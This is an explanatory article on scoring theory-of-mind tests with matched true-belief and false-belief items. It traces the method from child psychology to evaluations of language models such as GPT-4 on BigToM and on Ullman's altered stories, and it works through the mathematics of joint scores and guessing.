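# Scoring theory-of-mind tests by matched true-belief and false-belief items

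## What are true-belief and false-belief items?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to other people and use them to predict what those people will do. For example, someone uses it when they think "she'll go to the old office, nobody told her about the move". Psychologists mostly test it with short stories in which something changes, such as the location of an object, followed by a question about what a character thinks or will do. Each story and its question form an item. In a false-belief item, the character misses the change, so the correct answer differs from reality, whereas in a true-belief item the character sees the change and the correct answer matches reality. Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots, now often write both versions of each story, and some give credit only when a model gets both right.

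The term "theory of mind" comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 article "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, while researchers on child development began asking when children have a theory of mind.

In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out a problem with any simple test. As Bloom and German (2000) explain it, an observer can often predict what people will do by looking at the world and ignoring their minds. If the chocolate is in the basket and someone is searching for food, the observer can predict that she'll look in the basket without considering what she believes. To learn whether the observer is thinking about beliefs at all, an experimenter needs a case where the person's belief and the facts lead to different predictions.

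Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a case for children in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The children must say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the first cupboard, since nobody has told him about the move. Wimmer and Perner gave two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, which appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explains only a little of this, since the 4- to 6-year-olds had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of the cases where they answered wrongly.

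### The Sally-Anne task

Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the test its best-known form, in a study of autistic children. The experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble out and puts it in her own box. Sally comes back, and the child answers three questions:

- Where will Sally look for her marble? (the belief question; correct answer: the basket)
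- Where is the marble really? (the reality question: the box)
- Where was the marble in the beginning? (the memory question: the basket)

Only the belief question is about Sally's mind, but its answer is hard to interpret without the other two. A child who didn't notice Anne move the marble thinks it is still in the basket, so she will correctly answer "basket" to the belief question without considering what Sally believes. The experimenter can identify her with the reality question, because she will wrongly answer "basket" to that too. The memory question is used to identify a child who has forgotten that the marble started in the basket, and so can't name the basket even if he understands that Sally is mistaken.

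In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome answered the belief question correctly, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children.

### The anatomy of a pair

Sally's story forms a pair with a version in which she stays and watches Anne move the marble. The example below, about a barista called Noor, is slightly shortened from BigToM, a collection of test questions that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*.

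| | True-belief item | False-belief item |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy with something else, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. | The same |
| **The sentence that differs** | **Noor sees the swap.** | **Noor does not see the swap.** |
| Question | Does Noor believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk? | The same |
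| Correct answer | Almond milk | Oat milk |

In both versions, the pitcher starts with oat milk and ends up with almond milk, so a reality question or a memory question would have the same answer in each. The two items differ by one short sentence, which changes only the answer to the belief question.

Some pairs require the child to infer what the character saw. In the animated stories that Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) used in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, one character puts an object in a box, and a second character moves it to another box either before the first one leaves (true belief) or after (false belief). The first character leaves and comes back in both versions, so the two stories contain the same events in a different order. These stories are a little more demanding than Noor's, because the child has to work out who was in the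 room when the object moved, and that a person who was elsewhere didn't see it.

### Why psychologists added the true-belief item

The true-belief item began as a check on the youngest children. A three-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the new cupboard may not understand that a person can be wrong about where something is. But she may instead have found the story too long, lost track of the cupboards, or not understood a question about where somebody *will* look. Reality and memory questions only partly rule out these other explanations, because they are about the chocolate and not about Maxi. The true-belief item has the same characters, the same move and the same question about Maxi, so a child who gets it right can evidently cope with stories of this kind. *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017) describes the item's usual role as a baseline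 for younger children that rules out trouble with the narrative.

Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, pooled the published studies in which a character looks for an object. Across 32 groups, three-year-olds averaged 87% correct on true-belief items. Children of that age do badly on the false-belief version, so their difficulty seems to lie with the false belief rather than the story.

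A child can pass the true-belief item without understanding beliefs, simply by naming the place where the chocolate is. This is the same problem Dennett raised. It did not matter for the item's original purpose, which was to check whether the child could follow the story. The experimenters used the false-belief item to test whether she understood beliefs.

Because the true-belief item looked so easy, researchers seldom gave it to anyone older. Fabricius and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2017 and found 33 publications with true-belief data, while Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy mention hundreds of studies on false belief. But many children begin to fail true-belief items at about age four. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, still dispute the reasons with Fabricius.

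Some early true-belief items also differed from Noor's in a way that affects scoring. Fabricius and colleagues list one from Wimmer and Perner's 1983 paper in which somebody takes the object out while the character is away, then puts it back in the same place. The character sees none of this, so their belief is true by luck. All 24 of the four- and five-year-olds who heard this version answered correctly. The correct answer is the first location, as in the ordinary false-belief story, so a child who always names the first location gets both items right. The two correct answers differ only when the character watches the object go to a new place and it stays there. Pairs for language models generally follow this design.

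True-belief items were used with three-year-olds to avoid reading too much into failure, but a later test uses them to avoid reading too much into success. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a nonverbal test for patients with brain damage, in which a woman in a video points at one of two boxes and the patient has to indicate where a green object is. The test has 8 false-belief trials and 4 true-belief trials, along with memory checks and fillers. On the false-belief trials, the woman points at the wrong box. A patient who gets feedback might learn to always choose the opposite box, and would then do well on these trials without considering what the woman believes. The same strategy gives the wrong answer on the true-belief trials.

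### From children to question-answering programs

Computer scientists used both kinds of item before today's language models existed. In the 2010s, researchers trained small neural networks to read a few simple sentences and answer a question about them. Facebook's bAbI, a popular set of exercises, contained twenty kinds of toy puzzle. In a typical one, Mary goes to the bathroom and then to the office, and the network has to give her location. In 2017 Erin Grant, Aida Nematzadeh and Thomas Griffiths wrote Sally-Anne stories in the same style.

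A year later, in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) objected that such exercises defined success as one correct answer to one question. They argued that this doesn't guarantee that a network has kept track of what happened, which is why psychologists ask children several questions. They therefore asked four questions about each of three kinds of story.

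The true-belief story has four sentences: Anne enters the kitchen, Sally enters the kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. The false-belief story adds "Sally exited the kitchen" just before the move. In a third kind of story, Sally comes back after Anne has gone and finds out where the milk is, so Anne has a false belief about Sally's belief, which psychologists call a second-order false belief. The four questions are where the milk was at first (the memory question), where it is now (the reality question), where Sally will look, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. From the true-belief to the false-belief story, the memory answer stays "fridge" and the reality answer stays "pantry", while both belief answers change from "pantry" to "fridge".

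The authors also worried that the wording could give away the answer. If only some kinds of story contained a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", a network could learn to produce a fixed answer whenever that sentence appeared. So they made every container transparent, which means anyone who enters a room knows at once where things are.

Nematzadeh and colleagues counted a network as successful only if its accuracy exceeded 95% across all tasks. When each text contained a single story, the best version of each of the four networks scored 100%. When each text contained several stories, the four scored between 82.4% and 94.3%, so none succeeded.

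Those totals combine some very uneven results. When asked where Sally will look, the end-to-end memory network was right 78.2% of the time for true-belief stories and 17.3% for false-belief stories. The relation network, which had the best total, had no trouble with that question in false-belief stories but was right only 71.4% of the time in true-belief ones. Somebody who tested it on false belief alone, as the older tradition would suggest, would have missed the problem.

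These networks are now dated, and so to some extent is the dataset. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recall that critics soon found superficial shortcuts in the early machine versions of the test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues still use both true-belief and false-belief items, testing models on 12 scenarios that Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023. Each scenario has 16 versions, half with a true belief and half with a false one. They argue that models should be judged on both halves, because coping with either state of knowledge requires more general ability than a good false-belief score alone.

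### Three ways to score a pair

That still leaves open how to take both halves into account. Nematzadeh and colleagues reported accuracy for each kind of story separately, so their figures don't show how often a network got both versions of the same scenario right. Three scores are the obvious candidates:

- False-belief accuracy is the share of false-belief items with a correct answer. It ignores the true-belief items.
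- Mean accuracy is the share of single items with a correct answer, averaged over the two halves of the pairs.
- The joint score is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. Papers also write it as "TB ∧ FB" or "both".

The table applies all three to a made-up respondent who has answered four pairs.

| Pair | False-belief item | True-belief item | Credit for false-belief accuracy | Credit for mean accuracy | Credit for joint score |
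|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor's pitcher | right | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sally's marble | right | wrong | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Maxi's chocolate | right | wrong | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| The milk in the pantry | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** |

The same eight answers score 75% on false-belief accuracy, 50% on mean accuracy and 25% on the joint score. The scores differ only because of Sally's marble and Maxi's chocolate, which are split pairs, meaning pairs with exactly one item right. The two items in a pair have the same two possible answers but opposite correct ones, so a split pair means the respondent gave the same answer twice. In both of these pairs, the respondent named the object's old place whether or not the character had seen the move. False-belief accuracy gives full credit for that, mean accuracy gives half, and the joint score gives none.

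The milk pair is a double failure, meaning that the respondent got both items wrong. Its answers differed between the two versions, but it had them reversed. It said Sally would look in the pantry when she had missed the move and in the fridge when she had watched it. Getting the true-belief item right would have raised mean accuracy to 62.5% and left the other two scores unchanged.

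## What can a false-belief item alone fail to detect?

The correct answer to a false-belief item is usually one of two words, and a child can reach it in several ways without working out what anybody believes. A child who never noticed Anne moving the marble will give the correct answer in Sally's story, "basket", and so will a child who always names the first place in the story. A child who assumes that people in such stories must be wrong will also say "basket", because the marble is in the box and the basket is the only other option.

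The reality question identifies a child who missed the marble being moved, but not one who assumes that Sally is wrong. The second child knows where the marble is and answers the belief question by naming the other place. To detect this, the experimenter needs a story in which Sally is right, so that naming the other place gives the wrong answer.

Another shortcut, repeating whatever label a character reads, works on the unexpected-contents task, a kind of false-belief item that Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987. A child learns that a container holds something odd, such as sweets in a crayon box, and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it holds. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used stories of this kind to test language models. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and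 doesn't look inside, so she should think the bag contains chocolate. But a model can also answer "chocolate" just by repeating the label.

A language model may also recall the answer. Psychologists have published and discussed the classic stories for decades, so they are probably in the model's training text. Any respondent can also guess correctly.

The table shows the score each of these methods gets. In the true-belief item, Sally watches the move, or Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label.

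| Way of answering | False-belief item | True-belief item | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never registers the change | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Always names the first location | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Assumes the character must be wrong | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Repeats the label | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Recalls the answer to the published false-belief story | Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Tosses a coin | Right half the time | Right half the time | Passes a quarter of the time |
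| **Answers with reality** | **Wrong** | **Right** | **Fails** |

Unlike most of the others, the shortcut in the last row passes true-belief items but fails false-belief items, and three-year-olds come close to this pattern. True-belief items therefore can't replace false-belief items, because each type can detect shortcuts that produce correct answers on the other.

Whether a true-belief item detects a model that only repeats the bag's label depends on how the experimenter makes Sam's belief true. If Sam looks inside a bag of popcorn that is still labelled "chocolate", the model answers "chocolate" and is wrong. If the experimenter corrects the label to "popcorn" instead, the model answers "popcorn" and passes both the false-belief and true-belief items. Kosinski eventually used both versions.

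Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that a small language model sometimes copied a colour from the story and sometimes answered with the real colour. In their test, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The model was right only 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to name the real colour. When the story mentioned just one colour, the score rose to 94% because copying that colour was enough, so a test using only one-colour stories would have overstated the model's ability.

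### Ullman's alterations

The first version of Kosinski's study, posted in February 2023, used only false-belief stories. He ran each story a second time with the label and the contents swapped. This exposes a model that favors the word "chocolate", but not one that repeats the label, because the label gives the correct answer both times. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did well, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text.

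The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed, each in four ways. One was the story about Sam's popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The table gives GPT-3.5's preferred answer about what the character thinks and the probability it assigned to that answer.

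| Alteration | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | No reason to think chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it's popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| John's containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | Box | Chest (94%) |
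| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he'll move the cat, and John believes him | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

A model would give all eight answers if it repeated the label and always named the first location. It would also give them if it assumed the character must be wrong, or if it recalled the answer to the original story. So the alterations are good evidence that GPT-3.5 was using some shortcut on these stories, but they don't show which one.

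A few of the results are less reliable than the table suggests. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to think of popcorn either, so neither answer is correct. The wording of the question mattered too. When Ullman asked what Sam, delighted with her transparent bag, loves eating, GPT-3.5 leaned towards popcorn (58%). An earlier version of the paper had reported chocolate for this question. Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences, which seems unlikely to matter if the answer reflected a view about Sam's mind.

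Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then completely fails on 213 × 261 has scored over 99%, but it evidently hasn't learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that a few tasks a model can't solve can't be used to work out how many it can. I think both are right, about different claims. One clear failure is enough to cast doubt on a general ability if the altered story requires only that ability, but it takes more stories to find out how often a model fails.

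*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) expands Kosinski's 40 stories into 183 items, including true-belief versions and Ullman's alterations. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the false-belief items right, but 0% when the containers were transparent or when "in" became "on". An older model, text-davinci-002, got 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations.

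A score of 0% is more informative than a score near 50%, because a confused model would sometimes pick the right container by luck. GPT-4 evidently tended to attribute false beliefs consistently in stories of this kind. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training text may be responsible. People seldom write down the obvious, such as a character looking for something in the right place, so models may learn to expect a surprising ending. The researchers recommend pairing a difficult question with an easy one and requiring correct answers to both.

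Their own true-belief items for the labelled containers are less useful because they made the belief true by correcting the label. Nearly all the newer models did well on these items, but a model that only repeats labels would too.

### The faux pas test

In a faux pas story, somebody says something hurtful without knowing the fact that makes it hurtful. For instance, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa says that they're horrible and that she hopes Jill will replace them. The respondent has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, as it is in every story in the test.

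In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave this test and several others to people and to three language models. Meta's LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model on the other tests, but it beat the humans on this one, scoring 100% in all but one of its 15 sessions. GPT-4 did worse than the humans, mostly because it kept replying that the story didn't specify whether the speaker knew. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft had objected that a model biased towards one answer would pass if that answer was always correct (*Peer Review Information*, 2024).

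Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The speaker's remark suggests ignorance of the crucial fact in one version, knowledge of it in another, and neither in a neutral version. The researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. Compared with the neutral version, people and GPT-4 said "didn't know" more often when the remark implied ignorance and "knew" more often when it implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B also said "didn't know" more often when the remark implied ignorance, but when it implied knowledge, the model's answers didn't differ detectably from its answers to the neutral version.

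LLaMA2-70B's answers depended partly on the stories, but it was biased towards attributing ignorance, which raised its score on the original test. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. The original test probably ranked LLaMA2-70B and GPT-4 in the wrong order.

Their ordinary false-belief test included true-belief items but had a related weakness. In the true-belief version, the second character moves a *different* object while the first is away. This detects a model that names the last place mentioned. But the first character's object is still where they left it, so a model that always names the first location would get a perfect score. A child could do the same when Wimmer and Perner's character had the object put back. All three models scored at or near the maximum, and these items can't rule out that they did so by always naming the first location.

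### A rule about the word "sees"

Requiring opposite answers to the two halves of a pair rules out every shortcut in the first table except lucky coin flips, but it doesn't rule out keyword matching, which is only slightly more complex. Noor's two stories differ only in whether she "sees" or "does not see" the coworker swap the milk. A program could search for those words, name the new milk if it finds "sees" and the original milk if it finds "does not see", and get every pair of this kind right without any notion that Noor has a belief about the pitcher.

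Better-controlled items can have the same loophole. Steele and colleagues wrote stories in which Anna paints a cup one colour, Ben paints it another, and Carol sees only one of them do it. They used two colours and varied who painted last, so a model can't pass by copying the only colour in the story or by always naming the last one. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, much newer models than those Ullman and Shapira tested, made no errors. That is progress, but a program could pass by finding the name after "sees" and giving the colour that person used.

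To expose a rule of this kind, the experimenter has to change what the character knows without using the words the rule depends on. There are three common ways to do this:

- Someone tells the character about the change.
- The container is open or transparent, so the character can see the object on returning.
- Someone takes the object out while the character is away, then puts it back.

The table applies them to Sally's marble and two versions of the rule. Both versions give the marble's real location if Sally saw the move. If she didn't, the first gives the marble's original location, and the second the location where the marble isn't. Fabricius and colleagues think many young children reason much like the second version, and they call this perceptual access reasoning.

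| Story | Correct answer | Unless she saw it: the first place | Unless she saw it: where the marble isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally misses the move | Basket | Right | Right |
| Sally watches the move | Box | Right | Right |
| She misses the move, but Anne tells her | Box | Wrong | Wrong |
| She misses the move, but returns to an open box | Box | Wrong | Wrong |
| Anne takes the marble out and puts it back | Basket | Right | Wrong |

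A true-belief item in which the marble is put back can detect only the rule of naming the place where the marble isn't. An item in which Sally is told where the marble is can detect both rules. So can an item with an open box, as long as the story doesn't say that Sally "sees" the marble in it.

Kosinski's revised study gives each false-belief story three true-belief versions drawn from variants like these, and a model has to get all of them right. He argues that a superficial pattern is unlikely to produce the correct answer every time. This is reasonable, though a program that checked for a longer list of words would still answer correctly. Adding "tells" and "looks inside" to the list would be enough to handle several of his variants.

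The wording also matters. In Kosinski's version of the cat story, Mark phones John after the move and says the cat is now in the box. GPT-4 answered correctly, but the call is the last event in the story, so a model that names the last place mentioned would also pass. That can't be the whole explanation, since the call in his popcorn story ends with the word "chocolate" and GPT-4 still said "popcorn". Strachan and colleagues used a version closer to Ullman's, in which the call only announces that the move will happen, and GPT-4 failed it.

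Some researchers want to change the plot more thoroughly. The reviewer of Strachan and colleagues' paper offered a story in which Anna leaves her purse with Beth and goes to the bathroom. While Anna is gone, Beth only *thinks* about taking out the concert tickets. She moves them to another pocket once Anna is back. GPT-4 said that Anna would look in the original pocket. Like Sally's story, this one includes an absence and a move, but the move doesn't happen during the absence. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, also ask for tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. Ullman worried that any published collection of variants would become training material, and apologised in a footnote for probably having contributed to the problem.

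### Is a transparent bag a fair test?

Kosinski also argues, against Ullman, that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. He compares the transparent-container items to a well-known intelligence-test item that underprivileged children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5 might likewise have failed because it didn't understand transparency.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this with 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers, collecting 20 answers to each version from each model. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time. Explaining the word "transparent", either by replacing it with "see-through" or by adding that anyone could see inside, made no difference, which is fairly strong evidence against Kosinski's specific suggestion.

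Other additions to the story did raise GPT-4's score. It rose to 40% when the story said that the character looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it said that she looked and recognised what was inside. The model's main difficulty seems to have been inferring that a character who looks at the container knows what's in it.

Researchers dispute whether that counts as a failure of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute the result to a gap in the model's knowledge of the world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. Pi and colleagues say that inferring what someone recognises from what they look at is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. I find Pi and colleagues more convincing, because a true-belief item largely tests whether the respondent can infer what a character knows from what she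 could see. Their 90% also needs some caution, since telling the model that she recognises the contents gives it most of that inference. In a version where she instead "visualizes" what is inside, which gives her no new information, GPT-4 still reached 56%, so simply drawing attention to the contents may have produced about half of the improvement.

A better reason to distrust items with transparent containers is that people fail them too. In the supplement to Strachan and colleagues' paper, 757 people each answered one question about an object that somebody had moved. Like the models, they tended to say that the character would look in the old place when the containers were transparent, or when the object sat on top of them in plain view. In both cases the character can only learn about the move after coming back, and some people may have pictured her heading for the old place before she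 noticed anything. Pang and colleagues propose that wrongly inferring a false belief when the container is transparent would indicate explicit training on such tests, but many of these people made the same error, presumably without such training.

But people did well when the mover had warned the character about the plan, and when the question was about the mover. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the version with the warning. Kosinski's objection doesn't apply to that failure, because following a phone call doesn't require understanding transparency. It also doesn't apply to Ullman's results for the friend's testimony or for the label that Sam wrote herself. In a true-belief item that avoids the word "sees", having somebody tell the character the facts is therefore safer than making the container transparent.

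## What does the joint score measure, and what would guessing earn?

In BigToM, the source of Noor's story, a model gets credit for answering a false-belief item correctly only if it also gets the matching true-belief item right. Gandhi and colleagues published the accuracy on each type of item as well as the joint score. Those three numbers let us calculate how often a model got both items wrong, and so whether its mistakes look like guesses.

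To build BigToM, they wrote a template for a short story in which a character wants something and forms a belief, and then an event makes the belief out of date. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times with different people and events. By including or leaving out particular sentences, the researchers made 25 versions of each story. This gave 5,000 test items, each with two answer options. Their main results cover three kinds of question:

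| Kind of question | What the story says | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | Whether Noor sees the swap | Which milk she believes is in the pitcher |
| Forward action | Whether Noor sees the swap | Whether she uses the pitcher or goes back to the fridge for oat milk |
| Backward belief | Whether Noor uses the pitcher or goes back to the fridge | Which milk she believes is in the pitcher |

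Each kind of question has a true-belief and a false-belief version, and the story can either state or omit Noor's initial belief that the pitcher contains oat milk. Backward-belief questions are the hardest, because the story never says whether Noor saw the swap.

Gandhi and colleagues require the true-belief success because a model that never registered the swap would still pass the false-belief item.

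### Share of all pairs, or share of true-belief successes?

Gandhi and colleagues write that they evaluate the false-belief item "only if the model succeeded on the true belief version". This could mean either the joint score, which is the share of all pairs in which the model passes both items, or the conditional share, which is how often the model passes the false-belief item when it has passed the true-belief one.

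On backward-belief questions, with no example to learn from and no statement of the initial belief, GPT-4 got 86% of true-belief items and 53% of false-belief items right. Its published combined score was 40%. If that is the joint score, meaning the share of pairs with both items right, then GPT-4 got the false-belief item right in about 47% (40/86) of the pairs where it got the true-belief item right.

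GPT-4's accuracies show that the 40% must be the joint score. Out of every 100 pairs, it got 86 true-belief items and 53 false-belief items right. It failed the true-belief item in only 14 pairs, so it must have got both items right in at least 39. If 40% were the conditional share, it would have got both right in only about 34 (40% of 86).

The joint score also suits the rule's purpose better than the conditional share, which can be high even for a respondent who ignores what Sally knows. A respondent who names the marble's first location 90% of the time, whatever Sally saw, gets about 10 of every 100 true-belief items right. In 9 of those 10 pairs, they also get the false-belief item right. Their conditional share is therefore 90%, while their joint score is 9%.

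### What a guesser earns

The 9% comes from the formula *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that a respondent names the first location on any item, independently of the story. This respondent gets the false-belief item right with probability *q* and the true-belief item right with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance of getting both right is the product of the two.

| How often they name the first location | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Mean accuracy | Both right | Both wrong |
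|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Mean accuracy is 50% for all of these respondents. The joint score is highest for the fair coin, at 25%, and falls to 0 for anyone who always gives the same answer. This follows from rewriting *q*(1 − *q*) as ¼ − (*q* − ½)², which can't exceed ¼. So 25% is the most that this kind of guessing earns, and a biased guesser earns less. (With more than two items in a set the figure is lower still.)

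A respondent can also get a joint score of 0 while getting 50% of the false-belief items and 50% of the true-belief items right, as a coin-tosser would on average. This happens if they always name the first location in half of the scenarios, perhaps because a basket seems a likelier place for a marble, and always name the second location in the others. They then never get both items of a pair right. If *q*, the probability of naming the first location, varies between scenarios with mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected joint score is *m*(1 − *m*) − *v*. This matters for language models because the two stories in a pair are nearly identical, so whatever makes a model favour "basket" in one will usually be there in the other.

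The ceiling of 25% assumes that the respondent's two answers are independent once the scenario is fixed. Someone who sees both versions and realises that the answers must differ can guess which way round they go, and will be right half the time. The order of the answer options can have a similar effect on a model that always picks option (a):

- If both versions list the options in the same order, it gives the same answer twice and scores 0.
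- If the experimenter shuffles the order separately for each item, it scores about 25%.
- If the second version reverses the order of the first, (a) is either right both times or wrong both times. The model then scores 50%, provided that (a) is right in half of the pairs.

An experimenter who wants biased answering to score 0 should therefore keep the order the same within a pair.

### The limits set by the two accuracies

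GPT-4's accuracies on true-belief and false-belief items limit its joint score to between 39% and 53%. It failed 14 of every 100 true-belief items and 47 of every 100 false-belief items. If these failures were all in different pairs, 61 of every 100 pairs would contain a failure and 39 would have both items right. If the 14 true-belief failures were all in pairs where GPT-4 also failed the false-belief item, 53 pairs would have both right.

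Writing TB and FB for the two accuracies, the general limits are:

max(0, TB + FB − 1) ≤ joint score ≤ min(TB, FB)

The position within this range depends on the double failures, the pairs with both items wrong. Adding the number of correct true-belief items to the number of correct false-belief items counts each pair with both right twice, each split pair once, and each double failure not at all. Subtracting the total number of pairs, which counts every pair once, leaves the pairs with both right minus the double failures:

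joint score − double failures = TB + FB − 1

This holds however a respondent arrives at their answers. For the guessers in the table above, TB + FB equals 1, so they get both items wrong as often as they get both right.

### GPT-4's mistakes

For GPT-4's backward-belief answers, TB + FB − 1 is 39% and the joint score is 40%, so double failures are about 1%. The other cells follow by subtraction. The table gives the same breakdown for two other models that Gandhi and colleagues tested, and for a second run of GPT-4 in which the story stated the character's initial belief.

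| Backward-belief questions | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 46% | 13% | 1% |
| GPT-4, initial belief stated | 40% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 37% | 27% | 18% |
| LLaMA-65B | 40% | 16% | 13% | 31% |
| A fair coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The published figures are rounded to the nearest percentage point, so the double-failure rate could be off by up to 1.5 percentage points.

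GPT-4 was not tossing a coin on every item, and the table also doesn't fit it understanding some scenarios and guessing on the rest. To match its accuracies that way, GPT-4 would need to have understood 39% of the scenarios and guessed "Noor knows" about 77% of the time on the others. It would then have got both items wrong in about 11% of pairs and both right in about 50%. The actual figures were 1% and 40%, so when GPT-4 failed a pair, it had almost always given the same answer to both items.

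When the story stated the character's initial belief, GPT-4's false-belief accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, but its true-belief accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. The joint score stayed at 40%. GPT-4 had become more inclined to say in both versions that the character still held the initial belief, and it was no better at telling the two versions apart.

BigToM's control stories test this explanation. In these, a musician starts playing, and Noor either notices or doesn't. The pitcher contains oat milk throughout, so the two versions have the same correct answer. A model that tends to give the same answer to both versions should get both right or both wrong, which would put its joint score near the upper limit. GPT-4 made too few errors on the controls to tell, but weaker models show the pattern. According to the appendix by Gandhi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 83% and 82% of the two versions right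 on forward-action controls. Its joint score could have been anywhere from 65% to 82%, and it was 79%. For LLaMA-65B, the limits were 9% and 53%, and the score was 50%.

People found backward-belief questions hard too. Twenty participants, who read stories with the initial belief stated, got 82% of true-belief items right. Gandhi and colleagues also report a human score of 72%, which they describe in the text as false-belief accuracy but label in their chart as the joint score. If it is false-belief accuracy, people did slightly worse than GPT-4's 77% on false-belief items, and their joint score was between 54% and 72%. Under either reading, people's joint score was higher than GPT-4's 40%. It was also higher than the 49% GPT-4 got after seeing one worked example, which Gandhi and colleagues consider a fairer comparison because the participants had seen one.

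### When does the joint score add information?

The gap between the lower and upper limits equals the smallest distance from either accuracy to 0 or 100%. With accuracies of 86% and 53%, that is the 14 points between 86% and 100%, so the joint score can vary by 14 points. With both at 50%, it can be anything from 0 to 50%. If either accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, the two accuracies almost determine the joint score. On forward-action questions, for instance, GPT-3.5 got 97% of true-belief and 19% of false-belief items right. Its joint score had to be between 16% and 19%, and was 17%.

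Gandhi and colleagues report 24 joint scores for GPT-4, covering three kinds of question, four ways of prompting the model, and stories with and without the initial belief. All 24 are within one percentage point of the lower limit, TB + FB − 1. This is weak evidence for the 16 scores on forward questions, because GPT-4's accuracy on the true-belief items, the false-belief items or both was so high that the limits were never more than two points apart. The other eight scores, on backward-belief questions, are better evidence because the limits were between 8 and 24 points apart. The joint score was at the lower limit every time.

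So for GPT-4, the joint score is mean accuracy on a different scale. When there are no double failures, it equals twice the mean accuracy minus 100%, so a mean accuracy of 70% becomes 40%, and 90% becomes 80%. Anyone who had only the two accuracies could have predicted all 24 figures. The joint scores may give a better sense of how often GPT-4 handled a whole scenario, but the only information they add is that double failures were rare.

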